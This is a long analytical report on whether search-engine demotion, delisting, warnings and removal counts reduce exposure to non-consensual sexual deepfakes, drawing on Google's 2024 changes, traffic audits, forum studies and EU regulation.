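Demotion can push a lawful page far down the search results without its publisher finding out, so supporters of demotion need to show that it keeps a worthwhile number of people from seeing the fakes. Google says exposure fell by more than 70% on some searches after it changed its ranking in 2024. Outside estimates suggest that visits from search to two large deepfake sites fell by a fifth to a quarter. Both figures can be right because the first measures exposure and the second measures visits, but neither covers a recruiter searching for Irene's name.

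### What Google changed in 2024

Google started lowering sexual deepfakes in its results in the spring of 2024. A spokesperson confirmed the change in May, after months of lobbying by victims and campaigners, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Moves Deepfake Porn Sites Lower in Its Search Rankings* (2024). On July 31, Higham set out four measures:

1. Google ranks explicit fakes lower in searches that are likely to return them. When somebody searches for explicit fakes of a named person, Google tries to show good non-explicit pages instead, such as news articles, if any exist.
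2. After Google grants a request to remove an explicit fake, it tries to filter all explicit results out of similar searches about the same person.
3. Google also looks for copies of the removed image and removes those.
4. If Google has removed many pages from one site for showing explicit fakes, it ranks the site's other pages lower.

Only the first measure works without a request from anybody. The second and third help the person who asks, and the fourth also helps people who have never complained. If 200 women get Google to remove pages showing them from one site, that site's pages showing thousands of other women should also drop in the rankings. The fourth measure doesn't affect a new site until Google has removed pages from it.

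The fourth measure extended an existing rule. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains Search Algorithm Updates Around Deepfakes* (2024) compared Google's documentation before and after the announcement. Google had already warned in the old version that it might demote sites with many removals of non-consensual explicit images, and the new version explicitly mentioned fakes.

The first measure is harder to carry out, because Google has to tell a fake of an actor from a nude scene that the actor agreed to film. Higham called this a technical challenge. The measure also helps famous people more than it helps Irene, because there are no news articles about her that could replace the fake.

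### What fell by 70%

Higham claimed that the year's updates had "reduced exposure to explicit image results on these types of queries by over 70%". She meant queries that seek explicit fakes and include a person's name. The figure therefore excludes the recruiter, who searches for Irene's name alone, and anyone who types the name of a deepfake site.

Higham did not explain how Google counted exposure, so a 70% fall may not mean that 70% fewer people see a fake. Suppose that 100 people each ran one of these searches and used to get ten explicit images, or 1,000 in total, and that the total is now 300. If 70 of the searches now return no explicit images, 70 people no longer see a fake. If every search still returns three, all 100 people still find what they were looking for.

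"Explicit image results" also covers more than fakes. If Google pushed an actor's real nude scenes off the page along with the deepfakes, both could count towards the 70%. Higham did not give a starting level or say which countries the figure covered, and outsiders can't check it without Google's logs.

### Visits to two large sites

Navlakha reported in *Google is lowering deepfake porn in search rankings* that two of the most prominent deepfake sites got 21% and 25% less traffic from search in the first ten days of May 2024 than their average for the previous six months. The figures are estimates from Similarweb, a web traffic company separate from Google, and cover desktop computers in the United States.

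This is closer to measuring an audience, because it estimates visitors to a site rather than pictures on a results page. But ten days is a short period, and many people browse pornography on their phones. The comparison also has no control group, such as similar sites that Google had not demoted. The six-month average included January 2024, when fakes of Taylor Swift spread widely on X and probably sent extra visitors to these sites. Some of the fall in May may have been curiosity wearing off.

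Traffic to a single site can also change for reasons specific to that site, so data from two sites over ten days is weak evidence of the effect of a ranking change. Indicator reported that one leading nudification site received more than twice as many visits in October 2025 as its monthly average for the previous winter and spring, although total traffic to the ten leading tools had barely grown.

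Search Engine Roundtable followed one site, MrDeepfakes, for longer, using data from Semrush, a company that estimates how visible websites are in search results. The visibility of the site, which closed in 2025, fell by 11% on Google from April to May 2024, and by August 1 the drop looked closer to 40%. This suggests that the effect grew as Google made further changes. However, visibility depends on where a site ranks for a set of search terms, so a 40% fall doesn't mean that 40% fewer people reached the site.

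| Measure | What it counts | Searches and period | Change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's figure, from Higham | Exposure to explicit image results | Searches for explicit fakes of named people, 2024 | Down more than 70% | Google did not define exposure |
| Similarweb's estimate, from Navlakha | Visits from search to two sites | US desktop searches, first ten days of May 2024 against the six months before | Down 21% and 25% | Short period, no control group |
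| Semrush's estimate, from Search Engine Roundtable | Visibility of one site on Google | April to August 1, 2024 | Down 11%, then about 40% | Counts positions, not people |

Google's figure is much larger than Similarweb's partly because the two cover different searches. Suppose a third of a site's search visitors typed a person's name along with a word for fakes, and the rest typed the site's name or a general term for such material. If Google stopped 70% of the first group and none of the second, visits from search would fall by about 23%, close to what Similarweb found. The one-third share is invented, but the example shows how Google's figure could be accurate even if a site lost only a modest share of its traffic.

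Search remained the main route to at least one of these sites. Indicator reported in August 2024 that MrDeepfakes received 60% of its June traffic from unpaid search results, about two months after the demotion began. The Star's *Google moves deepfake porn sites lower in its search rankings* reported that the demoted sites still appeared in results and that some victims' advocates called the changes too little, too late.

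Nobody outside Google appears to have repeated the before-and-after comparison since 2024. Morgan, Farid and Nightingale found dedicated deepfake sites ranking high in early 2026, but largely in searches for the sites themselves, so their results don't show that demotion has failed for other searches.

Some evidence on name searches comes from Bangladesh, and it concerns a problem that site demotion barely affects. Dismislab, a research group that studies misinformation, searched Google for the name of a woman who had been harassed. More than half of the results were spam pages that used a supposed deepfake as bait, according to The Business Standard's *Deepfake clickbait tops Google search results for harassment victims*. Spammers had placed links on university and government domains, which tend to rank well. Most of the links led through a chain of sites to pornography or betting platforms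 and showed no explicit images of her.

A headline like that can harm someone who is looking for work, even if no fake exists. But she can't report a page under a policy on explicit images if the page doesn't contain one, so these pages don't add to the domain's count of removals. Google has a separate policy against exploiting a reputable site's ranking. The researchers said that spam headlines often stayed in the results after the pages had gone.

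### Searches for the tools

Nudification tools escape the fourth measure for a similar reason. They produce fakes for their users but don't usually host them, so Google has few or no pages to remove and no removal count to base a demotion on. Indicator pointed this out within days of Google's announcement and added that these sites were getting millions of visits from search.

Advertising was a second gap, because demoting a site in the ordinary results does not affect adverts above them. Google had promised to ban adverts for deepfake porn generators, but in one week Indicator found 15 different adverts by searching for nine phrases connected with such tools, and they led to ten apps or websites. This gap may have narrowed since. Of the 161 million visits to the ten most visited tool sites in the three months to February 2026, ISD classed only 1,406 as paid. It counted 4.39 million visits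 from display advertising on other sites separately.

In ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, Puglielli and Craanen (2025) also tested how easily people could find the tools. They started with a list of 31 tool sites, which together received 20.7 million visits in May 2025. Using a new browser account in the UK, they entered three common terms for such tools into Google, Bing and Yahoo. They recorded the position of the first result that led to a tool, and how many of the top 20 results did so. They counted both tools' own sites and forum pages that linked directly to a tool.

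On Bing, the top result for all three terms was a tool, and for one term every result led to a tool. Google and Yahoo gave more mixed results, but each ranked a tool first for at least one term. All nine searches returned at least one tool in the top 20.

Internet Matters, a British child safety organisation, ran a similar test a little later, in November 2025. Lai (2025), in *A year on*, describes entering three phrases into the same engines, with parental controls on the broadband connection and the engines' own filters set to moderate. She counted the tool sites on the first page, excluding adverts.

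| Phrase | Google (10 results) | Bing (10 results) | Yahoo (7 results) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phrase | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second phrase | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Third phrase | 9 | 2 | 2 |

For the first phrase, all three engines returned articles about the tools instead of the tools themselves, much as Google said it wanted to do for searches about fakes of named people. A different phrase on Google returned eight or nine tools out of ten results. An engine that had demoted the sites themselves would probably have shown fewer of them for every phrase. The pattern looks more like protection that depends on the wording of the search, although journalists may have used the first phrase so often that their articles pushed the tools down without any intervention by the engines.

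The two tests differ on which engine does worst. Bing did worst in Puglielli and Craanen's audit, but on Lai's second and third phrases Google returned 17 tools in 20 results and Bing returned 10. With only three phrases per test, the choice of phrase can decide the ranking. Puglielli and Craanen also picked terms that often appear in the tools' own web addresses, so a high count was likely. Neither test compared results before and after Google's changes, so neither can show whether the tools would have ranked even higher without them.

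Articles are not always a safe replacement either. In its 2026 report, ISD found that articles promoting particular tools, with links to them, were among the top results on all three engines. Some appeared on unrelated websites, including one about crochet. Coverage that condemns a tool can also send people looking for it. Puglielli and Craanen report that Google searches for one tool and others like it jumped after a British MP called for a ban in 2021.

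ISD's traffic figures give an idea of how much search engines could reduce visits to the tools. Of the 161 million visits to the ten leading sites, 52.5% were direct (people typed the address or used a bookmark), 25% came from unpaid search results and 16.1% came from links on other websites. If search engines removed all ten sites from their results, the immediate loss would be about a quarter of the visits. The loss could grow over time, because some direct visitors must have first found the site through search, and some people who follow a link from an article found the article through search.

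The ten sites in ISD's sample also had about five times as many monthly visits as the ten that Indicator tracks, probably because ISD included face-swapping and general image-editing tools that lacked safeguards. Some of the 40.3 million visitors who came to ISD's ten sites from search will have had harmless purposes, and demotion would affect them too.

### The attorneys general and the app stores

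State Attorneys General (2025) wrote to search engines in August 2025, asking them to treat searches for sexual deepfakes more like searches about suicide or bomb-making. For those searches, they argued, the engines already direct people to helplines, government pages and encyclopedia articles. Searches for deepfakes and the tools that make them returned direct links and lists of the best apps, with no warning beyond the occasional blurred thumbnail.

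The attorneys general wrote to the chief lawyers of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, asking each company to describe what, if anything, it was doing to demote, restrict or block sexual deepfakes and the tools that create them, and to commit to doing more. They said they respected the companies' free speech rights, and they did not threaten to sue. None of the three companies appears to have published a reply. Three months after the letter, Lai's test still found these tools filling most of the first page of results on all three search engines for one phrase, and on Google alone for another. In 2026, ISD found such tools on the first page of all three engines.

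App stores show that a company can clear such results when it decides to. In March 2026, ISD searched the Apple and Google stores for common nudification terms and found many apps. In June, the same terms returned none. App stores have an easier job than search engines because they approve the apps they carry and can delete them, and ISD warned that ordinary photo-editing apps in both stores could still be misused. Even so, Google's app store stopped returning nudification tools for terms similar to those that still worked on web search engines.

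### Evidence from film piracy

None of the traffic figures comes from a randomised experiment, which would show more reliably whether a lower position itself changes what people do. Sivan, Smith and Telang ran such an experiment on film piracy in *Do Search Engines Influence Media Piracy?* (2014). They had people look for a film on a customised search engine and randomly varied whether legal or pirate links were more prominent. Compared with people who saw unaltered results, those who saw legal links first were more likely to choose a legal source, and those who saw pirate links first were more likely to choose piracy. The effect held even among people whose first search suggested they wanted a pirated copy.

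That last finding is the useful one here because it suggests that people looking for unlawful material don't always keep going when it becomes less convenient. But someone who wants to watch a film is usually satisfied by a legal copy. Someone looking for a fake of a particular woman has no lawful equivalent, and a news article about deepfakes is a poor substitute, so more of these people will probably scroll down or try again. The experiment also can't show what people do after months of demotion, when they may have learned a site's address.

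The comparison probably understates the effect for the recruiter. A recruiter isn't looking for a particular film and will stop reading once the first few results give a general picture of Irene, so moving the fake down the page could make the recruiter much less likely to see it.

### Warnings to people who search

A search engine can also show a message to the person searching. Since 2013 Google has put one above the results when it judges that somebody is looking for child sexual abuse material. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested a new version of this message, which Google introduced in 11 places in February 2025. The old version mostly told people where to report such material, while the new one warned of the consequences of looking for it and offered confidential help.

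The researchers, several of whom work for Google, compared nine countries that got the new message with five that had no message at any point. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

T is the share of search sessions in which somebody who had already searched for this material did so again, measured in the nine countries before (T₁) and after (T₂) the message changed. C is the same share in the comparison countries. In an invented example, the share falls from 40% to 37% in the nine countries and rises from 38% to 38.8% in the comparison countries. The estimated effect is −3 − 0.8, or −3.8 percentage points. Subtracting the rise in the comparison countries removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, as long as the shares would have moved in parallel had the message stayed the same.

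The real estimate was also a fall of 3.8 percentage points in the share of sessions that included a second search for the material (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0), based on more than a million sessions. A check limited to European countries found a fall of 5.6 points. Another, which compared languages within the same countries, failed because the groups were already following different trends.

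The study is careful but narrow. It compared a new message with an old one, so it can't show the effect of having a message at all. Google did not assign countries at random, and the researchers had only three weeks of data from before the change. News stories in Denmark and Austria also disturbed the comparison for about two weeks, probably making the effect look smaller. The study measured repeat searches within one session, not how many people saw abuse material, which Google already tries to keep out of these results. Someone who left Google and continued in another browser would look the same in the data as someone who gave up.

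Warnings may work less well on people looking for fakes of adults. In many countries it isn't a crime to look at a sexual deepfake of an adult, so a message about legal consequences would deter people less. The closest evidence that Umbach and colleagues cite is from earlier randomised experiments with decoy websites, in which warnings dissuaded some men from continuing. For ethical reasons, those sites advertised "barely legal" pornography instead of child abuse material. The samples were modest, but the results suggest that a warning can work even when the advertised material is legal.

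In *Think Twice Before You Search*, Nagaraj Rao and Thakur (2025) study warnings for NCII itself, on social media as well as search engines. They say the use of search to find such images is under-studied, and they present deterrence messages as one way to reduce the harm. A search engine could test these messages by showing a warning to a random half of the people who search for sexual deepfakes, then comparing how many in each half click on a site that hosts them. Umbach and colleagues recommend a randomised trial for future messages about child abuse material.

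### How much smaller the audience gets

The share of visits that come through search limits how much any ranking change can reduce views. For the large deepfake sites, that share was probably between a half and two thirds before the demotion. Bloomberg found that Google supplied almost half of their traffic in mid-2023. If MrDeepfakes still got 60% of its visits from search after losing a quarter of its search visitors, it would have started at about two thirds.

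With those shares, the 21% to 25% fall that Similarweb estimated would mean roughly 10% to 17% fewer visits overall. If a quarter of the lost visitors found another way in, the reduction would be 8% to 13%. If search visits had fallen by 40% by August, in line with Semrush's visibility estimate, the overall reduction would be 20% to 27% before allowing for visitors who returned by another route.

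The evidence that demotion reduced the audience of the big hosting sites in 2024 is reasonably good, because two outside companies found a drop at about the time Google said it made the change. The size of the reduction is much less certain, and nobody has shown whether it lasted. There is no evidence that the 2024 changes reduced visits to the tools.

There is no traffic data on whether demotion reduces views in searches for a private person's name. Unlike delisting, demotion is limited by the number of other pages Google can rank above the fake. If thirty pages mention Irene, Google can push the fake to the third or fourth screen, where few recruiters will look. If someone has a rare name and appears on only six other pages, the fake may come seventh and still be on the first screen, unless Google fills the space with pages about other people.

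## Does the material stay hidden, or return and move elsewhere?

Pushing the fake of Irene down the results helps her only while it stays there, and recruiters may be looking her up for decades. A copy can appear at a new address, or a trace of the fake can linger in the results after the page has gone. The people who post and view fakes can also move to other sites, search engines or countries. Researchers have some direct measurements of lingering results from 2026. The best evidence on displacement comes from the closure of a large site, which is very different from a change in its ranking.

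### Results for pages that no longer exist

US authorities seized two domains in June 2026, taking their pages offline. Any search result from those domains after that date is outdated, so researchers could test how quickly search engines remove such results. Agora Digitale Transformation, a Berlin think tank, did this in two audits of European politicians.

*Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) describes the first audit. Between July 16 and 20, Shultz searched Google for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments in all 27 EU countries. He limited the results to 160 sites known for hosting sexual deepfakes, leaked pictures of celebrities or candid photographs taken without consent. To do this, he built eight custom Google search engines, each covering 20 of the sites, and used a program to send the names and collect the results.

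Some sites might return a result for any name, so he also tried 100 invented names. Seven matched real adult performers, and the other 93 returned nothing. A hit therefore usually means that somebody put that name on the site, but a person still has to check that the page is about the politician.

Shultz found 147 politicians, 138 of them women, whom the sites showed in sexual deepfakes or associated with them. After he adjusted for age, prominence and other factors, the odds of this were 33 times higher for women than for men. But *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes* (Rochel, 2026) reports that the search led directly to fake images or videos in only 38 cases. The other politicians turned up through traces of removed content or through pages that invited visitors to make a fake. The traces included 47 records from a single seized domain, which Google still returned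 more than a month after the seizure.

For the second audit, reported in *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 sites for all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) between September 26 and 30. They found 50 MEPs, 46 of them women, and sorted the results into five categories.

| What the search returned | MEPs |
|---|---|
| Fake sexual images that were still online | 8 |
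| A "gateway" page, with the MEP's biography or portrait next to a link to a nudification tool | 22 |
| A live page under the MEP's name, ordinary photos to make a fake from, or a forum request for one | 11 |
| A result whose content nobody could find any more, or which may never have had any | 37 |
| A result from a domain that authorities had seized | 26 |

One MEP can appear in several rows. The last two rows together cover 46 different MEPs with leftover results, nearly six times as many as had fakes still online.

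Ten MEPs still had results from a domain seized in June, more than three months earlier. Ten had results from the sites that New York prosecutors seized in September, but a delay of a few weeks is fairly normal. At least six of the 26 must have had results from other seized domains. Shultz wrote in the first brief that the New York seizures eliminated the exposure of 19 national politicians. That may be true of the pictures, but the second audit suggests that searches for some of their names still returned results from the seized sites.

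A search engine detects that a page has gone only when its crawler next visits, and crawlers may visit small sites rarely. The delay may be longer on a seized domain if every address leads to the same police notice, because the software has to detect that the notice has replaced the page.

These audits show what is in Google's index rather than what people usually see. In an ordinary search for an MEP's name, a leftover record competes with thousands of news stories and may rank 400th. The custom searches excluded those stories. Google can also distinguish automated searches from typed ones and may return different results, which is why researchers typed 1,000 queries by hand for *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), a study of Google and Reddit. The counts probably overstate the politicians' exposure. A leftover record could do more damage to Irene, because only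 about thirty pages mention her, but neither audit covered private people.

After a fake's page has gone offline, a recruiter can still read its title in search results. View counts don't capture this, because nobody can view the fake itself. Rochel reports that Agora asks for more attention to search engines because these leftover results can harm people's reputation and mental health.

### Automatic de-indexing of seized domains

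Shultz and colleagues propose that search engines remove all results from a domain once authorities have seized it. They point out that each request under EU data protection law can remove at most one address for one person. Google lets people report outdated results, but someone would have had to report the 47 leftover records one by one, and the politicians may not have known about them.

The usual objections to suppression are weak when authorities have seized the domain. The search engine does not have to judge whether an image is fake or whether anyone consented, because the authorities have already acted. De-indexing also cannot hide a lawful article, since the domain's content is already offline. The main risks are that the seizure was a mistake or that the domain later passes to a new owner, so search engines would need a way to lift the block. Authorities would also have to tell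 search engines which domains they had seized.

EU lawmakers could probably regulate Google more easily than the sites. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, puts its strongest duties on very large services, including Google Search. These services must assess risks such as gender-based violence. The 200 sites are small, and many are registered or hosted outside the EU.

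The proposal would have helped up to 26 of the 50 MEPs, but not the eight whose fakes were still online or the 22 with gateway pages. It would not help Irene either unless somebody seized the foreign site, although she would face the same lag if the host deleted the page.

### Spam under a victim's name

In Dismislab's investigation, spam took up more than half of the Google results for a harassed woman's name. The investigation used ordinary name searches, so it shows how highly the results ranked, which the Agora audits cannot, but it covers far fewer people.

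Toma's *First harassed by a deepfake then by porn links dominating search results* describes the case of a woman from Assam, India. Investigators say an Instagram account with more than a million followers used AI-generated images to impersonate her. In July 2025 police arrested her former partner, who they allege earned about $12,000 from fabricated explicit content. Within a week, spammers were using her name to attract clicks.

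A search for her name on July 21 returned 109 results, 59 of them spam. Five of the spam results were on the first page, including the top two, which promised sexual videos of her. The third result was a news video explaining how her former partner had framed her. Of the spam results, 21 were on Cornell University's domain and 20 on New York State's, because spammers exploit weak upload tools and outdated software on reputable sites. Over the next four weeks, the researchers repeated the search from three accounts with cleared histories, through connections in Singapore, Tokyo and Amsterdam. The results were much the same each time, and the researchers counted at least 29 domains carrying the spam.

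The headlines of dead pages lingered while new spam kept appearing on other trusted domains, so the woman would have needed to keep checking even if Google had removed all 59 results on the first day.

Neither hash matching nor Google's policy on explicit images can do much about these pages, because they usually contain no explicit picture of her. Google can't sensibly demote all of Cornell's website, but it can act against one section. If she lived in a country with a right to be forgotten, she could ask Google to delist the pages one address at a time.

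Toma describes a second case, in which a clip from a Dhaka teacher's live-streamed class spread online and searches for her name then returned similar spam on an American university's domain. Spammers used both women's names because the women were already attracting attention. Hardly anyone searches for Irene, so this is less likely to happen to her unless her case reaches the news.

The gateway pages in the Agora audit can also harm a person without showing a fake. A search for an MEP can lead to a page with her portrait and a link to a tool that will generate a nude version of it. Removing every existing fake of her would leave that page in place.

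### The closure of MrDeepfakes

The website MrDeepfakes began as a replacement for Reddit's deepfakes forum, launching a week after Reddit banned the forum in 2018. Its operators closed it permanently on May 5, 2025, blaming the withdrawal of a "critical service provider". The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act on April 28, but nobody has confirmed that the vote caused the closure.

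Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied whether these events reduced the posting of sexual deepfakes elsewhere. They collected posts from three forums over 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025, 23 of them after the vote. The forums were 4chan, an anonymous message board, and two others that they called Website A and Website B to avoid sending visitors there.

Simply comparing the number of posts before and after would be misleading, because a forum may have been growing anyway. They used a method called synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without the two events. Each forum has sections for ordinary pornography as well as sections for fakes. The researchers combined the ordinary sections into a weighted average that followed the fakes section as closely as possible before April 28. They then measured the gap between the two:

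gap(t) = Y(t) − Σⱼ wⱼ · Xⱼ(t)

Y(t) is the number of posts in the fakes section in week t, and Xⱼ(t) is the number in ordinary section j. The weights wⱼ are non-negative and add up to 1.

In an invented example, the fakes section gets 150 posts a week before the vote, and two ordinary sections get 100 and 300. Weighting the ordinary sections by 0.75 and 0.25 also gives 150. If they later get 120 and 320 posts, the expected number for the fakes section is 0.75 × 120 + 0.25 × 320 = 170. If it gets 250, that is 80 more than expected.

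The researchers ran a placebo test to judge whether a gap was unusual. They treated each ordinary section in turn as if it were the affected one and measured how far it moved from its own weighted average. If the fakes section moved the furthest of 27 sections, relative to how well the average had fitted before, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037. 4chan had only ten usable sections, so its p-value could not be lower than 0.1.

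| Section | Measure | Average weekly gap | Rank in placebo test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A, fakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
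| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

Posting rose above the expected level on all three forums and did not fall significantly in any section. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also read a sample of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's requests section and found that 86.1% asked for a sexual deepfake. Most of the people named or described seemed to be private individuals, such as girlfriends, wives, coworkers and classmates. Shultz reports that activity on 4chan's requests board nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026, before the board closed in May 2026.

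Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compare their results with the effects of two 2018 US laws against online sex trafficking. Two large sites for sex adverts closed within about two weeks of the laws passing, but within months there were more adverts and more visitors on offshore sites.

### How much of the growth was displacement?

The study is good evidence that sexual deepfakes did not decline on these forums, but weaker evidence that people moved there from MrDeepfakes, because some of the growth may have other causes.

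On Website A, posting began to diverge from the expected level in mid-March, well before the vote and the closure. Users may have anticipated the law or reacted to a UK online safety deadline on March 16. Moving the start of the test to that date hardly changed the gap, which was 763 posts a week. The 4chan figures are also hard to interpret, because the whole site was offline from April 14 to 25.

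The growth also looks too large to have come only from one site's users. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts with media over about seven years, or roughly 134 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that number a week. MrDeepfakes was probably busier than its average by the end, but much of the new posting must still have come from elsewhere. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also describe clear net growth beyond displacement. Cheaper and better AI tools could have produced that growth without any law or closure.

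On Website B, the "AI-generated" label covers anything made with AI tools, including pictures of people who do not exist. The "Fakes" label, which covers images altered to look like somebody else, is a closer match for sexual deepfakes, and it showed no significant change.

Evidence conflicts on whether politicians appear less often on sexual deepfake sites in countries with laws against such material, as they might if the laws deterred people. Shultz's blog post *Who Gets Deepfaked?* describes a pilot study of about 2,200 politicians in eight democracies, which found lower exposure in countries with explicit laws. His much larger July audit, which has the same title, found no such difference. People who post on an offshore site may live in a different country from the politician, so her country's law may not deter them.

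### Why a closure differs from hiding a site in search

Closing a site shuts out everyone, including regular users who type its address, so anyone who wants to carry on must go elsewhere. Suppression leaves the site running and affects people who would have arrived through search, so those who post there have much less reason to move. A site could lose half its audience this way without losing any contributors, and the study, which counted posts and contributors, would have shown no change.

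The new law further complicates matters because it threatened people who publish fakes with prison, which a search engine does not do when it lowers a page. Its requirement that platforms remove images had not yet taken effect when the 48 weeks ended, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no sign of removals on the forums.

They suspect that search demotion would deter few people, because dark-web markets keep growing even though they are hard to find and use. That comparison fits people who already want a fake and will make some effort to find one, but not a recruiter who searches for Irene's name and has never heard of these forums.

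Displacement can even help Irene with the recruiter. Website A shows its fakes section only to registered users, so search engines' crawlers cannot open it. Suppose the man who posted the fake of her moves it there from the open web. The researchers would count the fake as only moved, and the forum's members could still see it. But it would no longer come up when an employer searched for her name, unless somebody copied it to a public page.

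### New addresses, other engines and other countries

An operator can also bring a hidden site back without moving its users. Website A had several mirrors (copies of the site at other addresses), used several domain registrars and changed domain name service providers. On a smaller scale, Morgan, Farid and Nightingale found that 11 of the 400 addresses they checked redirected to sites they had already counted, according to Novaknown. If Google removes one address hosting the fake, a mirror with no removals on record can take its place, though hash matching could still recognise the picture.

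Shultz writes in his blog post that deleted images reappear elsewhere within hours, though he gives no count. The person pictured may be the only one watching for new copies. Qiwei and colleagues describe people who pay for services that scan the web for their images, hire lawyers or receive alerts from monitoring sites, and who find all of this traumatic.

Some smaller search engines take their results from a larger one, so a removal by Google or Bing may carry over to them, but Irene can't assume it will. Differences between engines matter less when the searcher is a recruiter, who has no reason to try a second one.

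People can also get around a delisting by searching from another country, or appearing to. After *Google v CNIL*, a French delisting need not apply in New York, and a person in France can use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be searching from somewhere else. Website B's administrators said they would follow the UK's age-check rules but encouraged users to connect through a VPN. Few recruiters, however, will use a VPN to look up a job applicant.

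### How to test suppression on its own

An experiment on suppression would need to hide some material and leave similar material visible, while the hosts and the law stay the same. Google could run one on the deepfake sites it demotes on its own initiative, by demoting a random half immediately and the rest six months later. Comparing the two groups would show how many visitors the demoted sites lost. To measure displacement, researchers would also need volunteers who let them record their browsing, because Google's logs don't show who switched to another search engine. They would need to report results for name searches separately from those for explicit searches for fakes.

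Leaving half of the sites visible for six months is hard to justify if Google already expects demotion to work. Google could instead remove the page from its results for everyone who asks and, for a random half of them, also check regularly for new copies. A year later, researchers would count how many people in each group had the picture back in the results for their name. If it returned for 30% of people without the checks and 20% with them, the study would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

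Outside researchers can't randomly choose which search results a rule affects, but they can compare affected results with similar ones the rule doesn't cover. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* does this with Google's practice of keeping explicit Reddit posts out of its AI summaries. Ofcom's image-matching measure allows a similar comparison because it covers what UK users can reach. Researchers could search the same names on the same engines in Britain and Ireland every month and compare how often known fakes appear. Ideally, they would already have records from before September 30, 2026, when the measure took effect. If the engines apply the matching worldwide, the two countries would show the same results even if the measure worked.

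## Do high removal counts mean less harm to the person depicted?

Without experiments like these, companies and charities mostly report how many images or addresses they have removed. A high total shows that somebody is acting on requests and matches, but not whether Irene is better off, because an engine that hides nearly every fake within days could report the same total as one that hides a small fraction after months.

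### What each total counts

Google's best-known removal figures are for right-to-be-forgotten requests. It counts the requests it receives, the links people submit, and the links it delists or keeps, according to Google's *Updating our “right to be forgotten” Transparency Report*. By February 2018 it had received 655,000 requests covering almost 2.5 million links and had agreed to remove 43.4% of the links, Fortune (2018) reported. By 2026 the total had reached 7.8 million pages, according to the figure Keller cited to the US Senate.

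These totals don't show how many of the pages contained fakes. *Five Years of the Right to Be Forgotten*, a study of 3.2 million submitted web addresses, found that 17% of removals concerned a person's legal history, such as a crime. The number of requests is also a poor guide to the number of people affected, because 1,000 requesters made 16% of all requests. The sites with the most delisted pages include Facebook, X and YouTube, according to Zee Business' *FB, X & YouTube pages most delisted from Google Search*.

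Growth in the totals is hard to interpret too. Poles sent Google nearly 24,200 requests in 2025, up from about 13,800 the year before, and Google approved about half, according to Polskie Radio. Most asked it to remove links to false content. The 75% rise could mean that more false pages are spreading, or that more Poles know they can ask for removal.

Microsoft reports NCII removal requests separately in its *Digital Safety Content Report*. In 2025 it received 1,086 requests and acted on 723 of them (66.57%). The figures combine Bing with services such as OneDrive, Outlook and Xbox, so outsiders can't tell how many requests concerned search results. Microsoft also doesn't explain why it didn't act on the other 363.

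Microsoft gives much more detail about child sexual abuse material. In Bing alone, it acted on 645,118 items in 2025 and found 99.38% of them through PhotoDNA and other proactive checks. But its 2025 figures do not include the number of matches with StopNCII's hashes.

Microsoft did publish one such figure earlier, in *An update on our approach to tackling intimate image abuse*, which announced its partnership with StopNCII in 2024. It said it had acted on 268,899 images in the Bing pilot by the end of August. That is nearly 250 times the number of requests Microsoft received in all of 2025. One request can cover several images, but the gap is large enough to suggest that matching finds many copies that nobody would have reported.

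StopNCII's totals measure how many people use it. In November 2025, the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) reported 2 million images, 97% more than a year earlier, and over 785,000 cases. "Protect" in the title means that StopNCII holds a hash of the image. A hash blocks an image only when a partner finds a match, and the announcement doesn't report how many matches partners found. The total could therefore double without partners removing any more images.

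The Revenge Porn Helpline comes closer to measuring results, because its staff check whether the images they report come down. Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025* gives a success rate of over 90% for more than 450,000 images since 2015. Roughly 45,000 may therefore have stayed online, and Mortimer writes that the people shown in such images don't know whether others are still viewing or resharing them. The helpline received only 63 reports of shared synthetic images in 2025, against 58 in 2024. Victims often don't know that a deepfake of them exists, so Mortimer does not take the low count as a sign that deepfakes are rare.

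The table shows how the fake of Irene would enter these totals if it sat at twelve addresses and she used each service.

| Published total | What one unit is | What Irene would add |
|---|---|---|
| Google's right-to-be-forgotten requests | A request under European privacy law | 0 if she uses Google's form for sexual images instead |
| Microsoft's NCII requests | A request about Bing or another Microsoft service | 1 or more |
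| Images in the Bing pilot | An image, but Microsoft did not say whether copies count separately | 1 or 12 |
| StopNCII cases | A submission by one person | 1 |
| StopNCII images | A hash | 1 for each version she submits |

### What the Digital Services Act adds

EU law requires the largest search engines to do more than publish totals. The European Commission can designate a search engine as "very large" if it has more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, as Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) explains. Google Search and Bing both have this status. Under the DSA they must:

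1. assess, at least once a year, how their services could contribute to serious risks, including illegal content, violations of privacy and gender-based violence;
2. take reasonable and effective measures against those risks, which can include changing how they rank results;
3. pay for an independent audit every year;
4. publish a transparency report every six months, and later the risk assessments and audit results.

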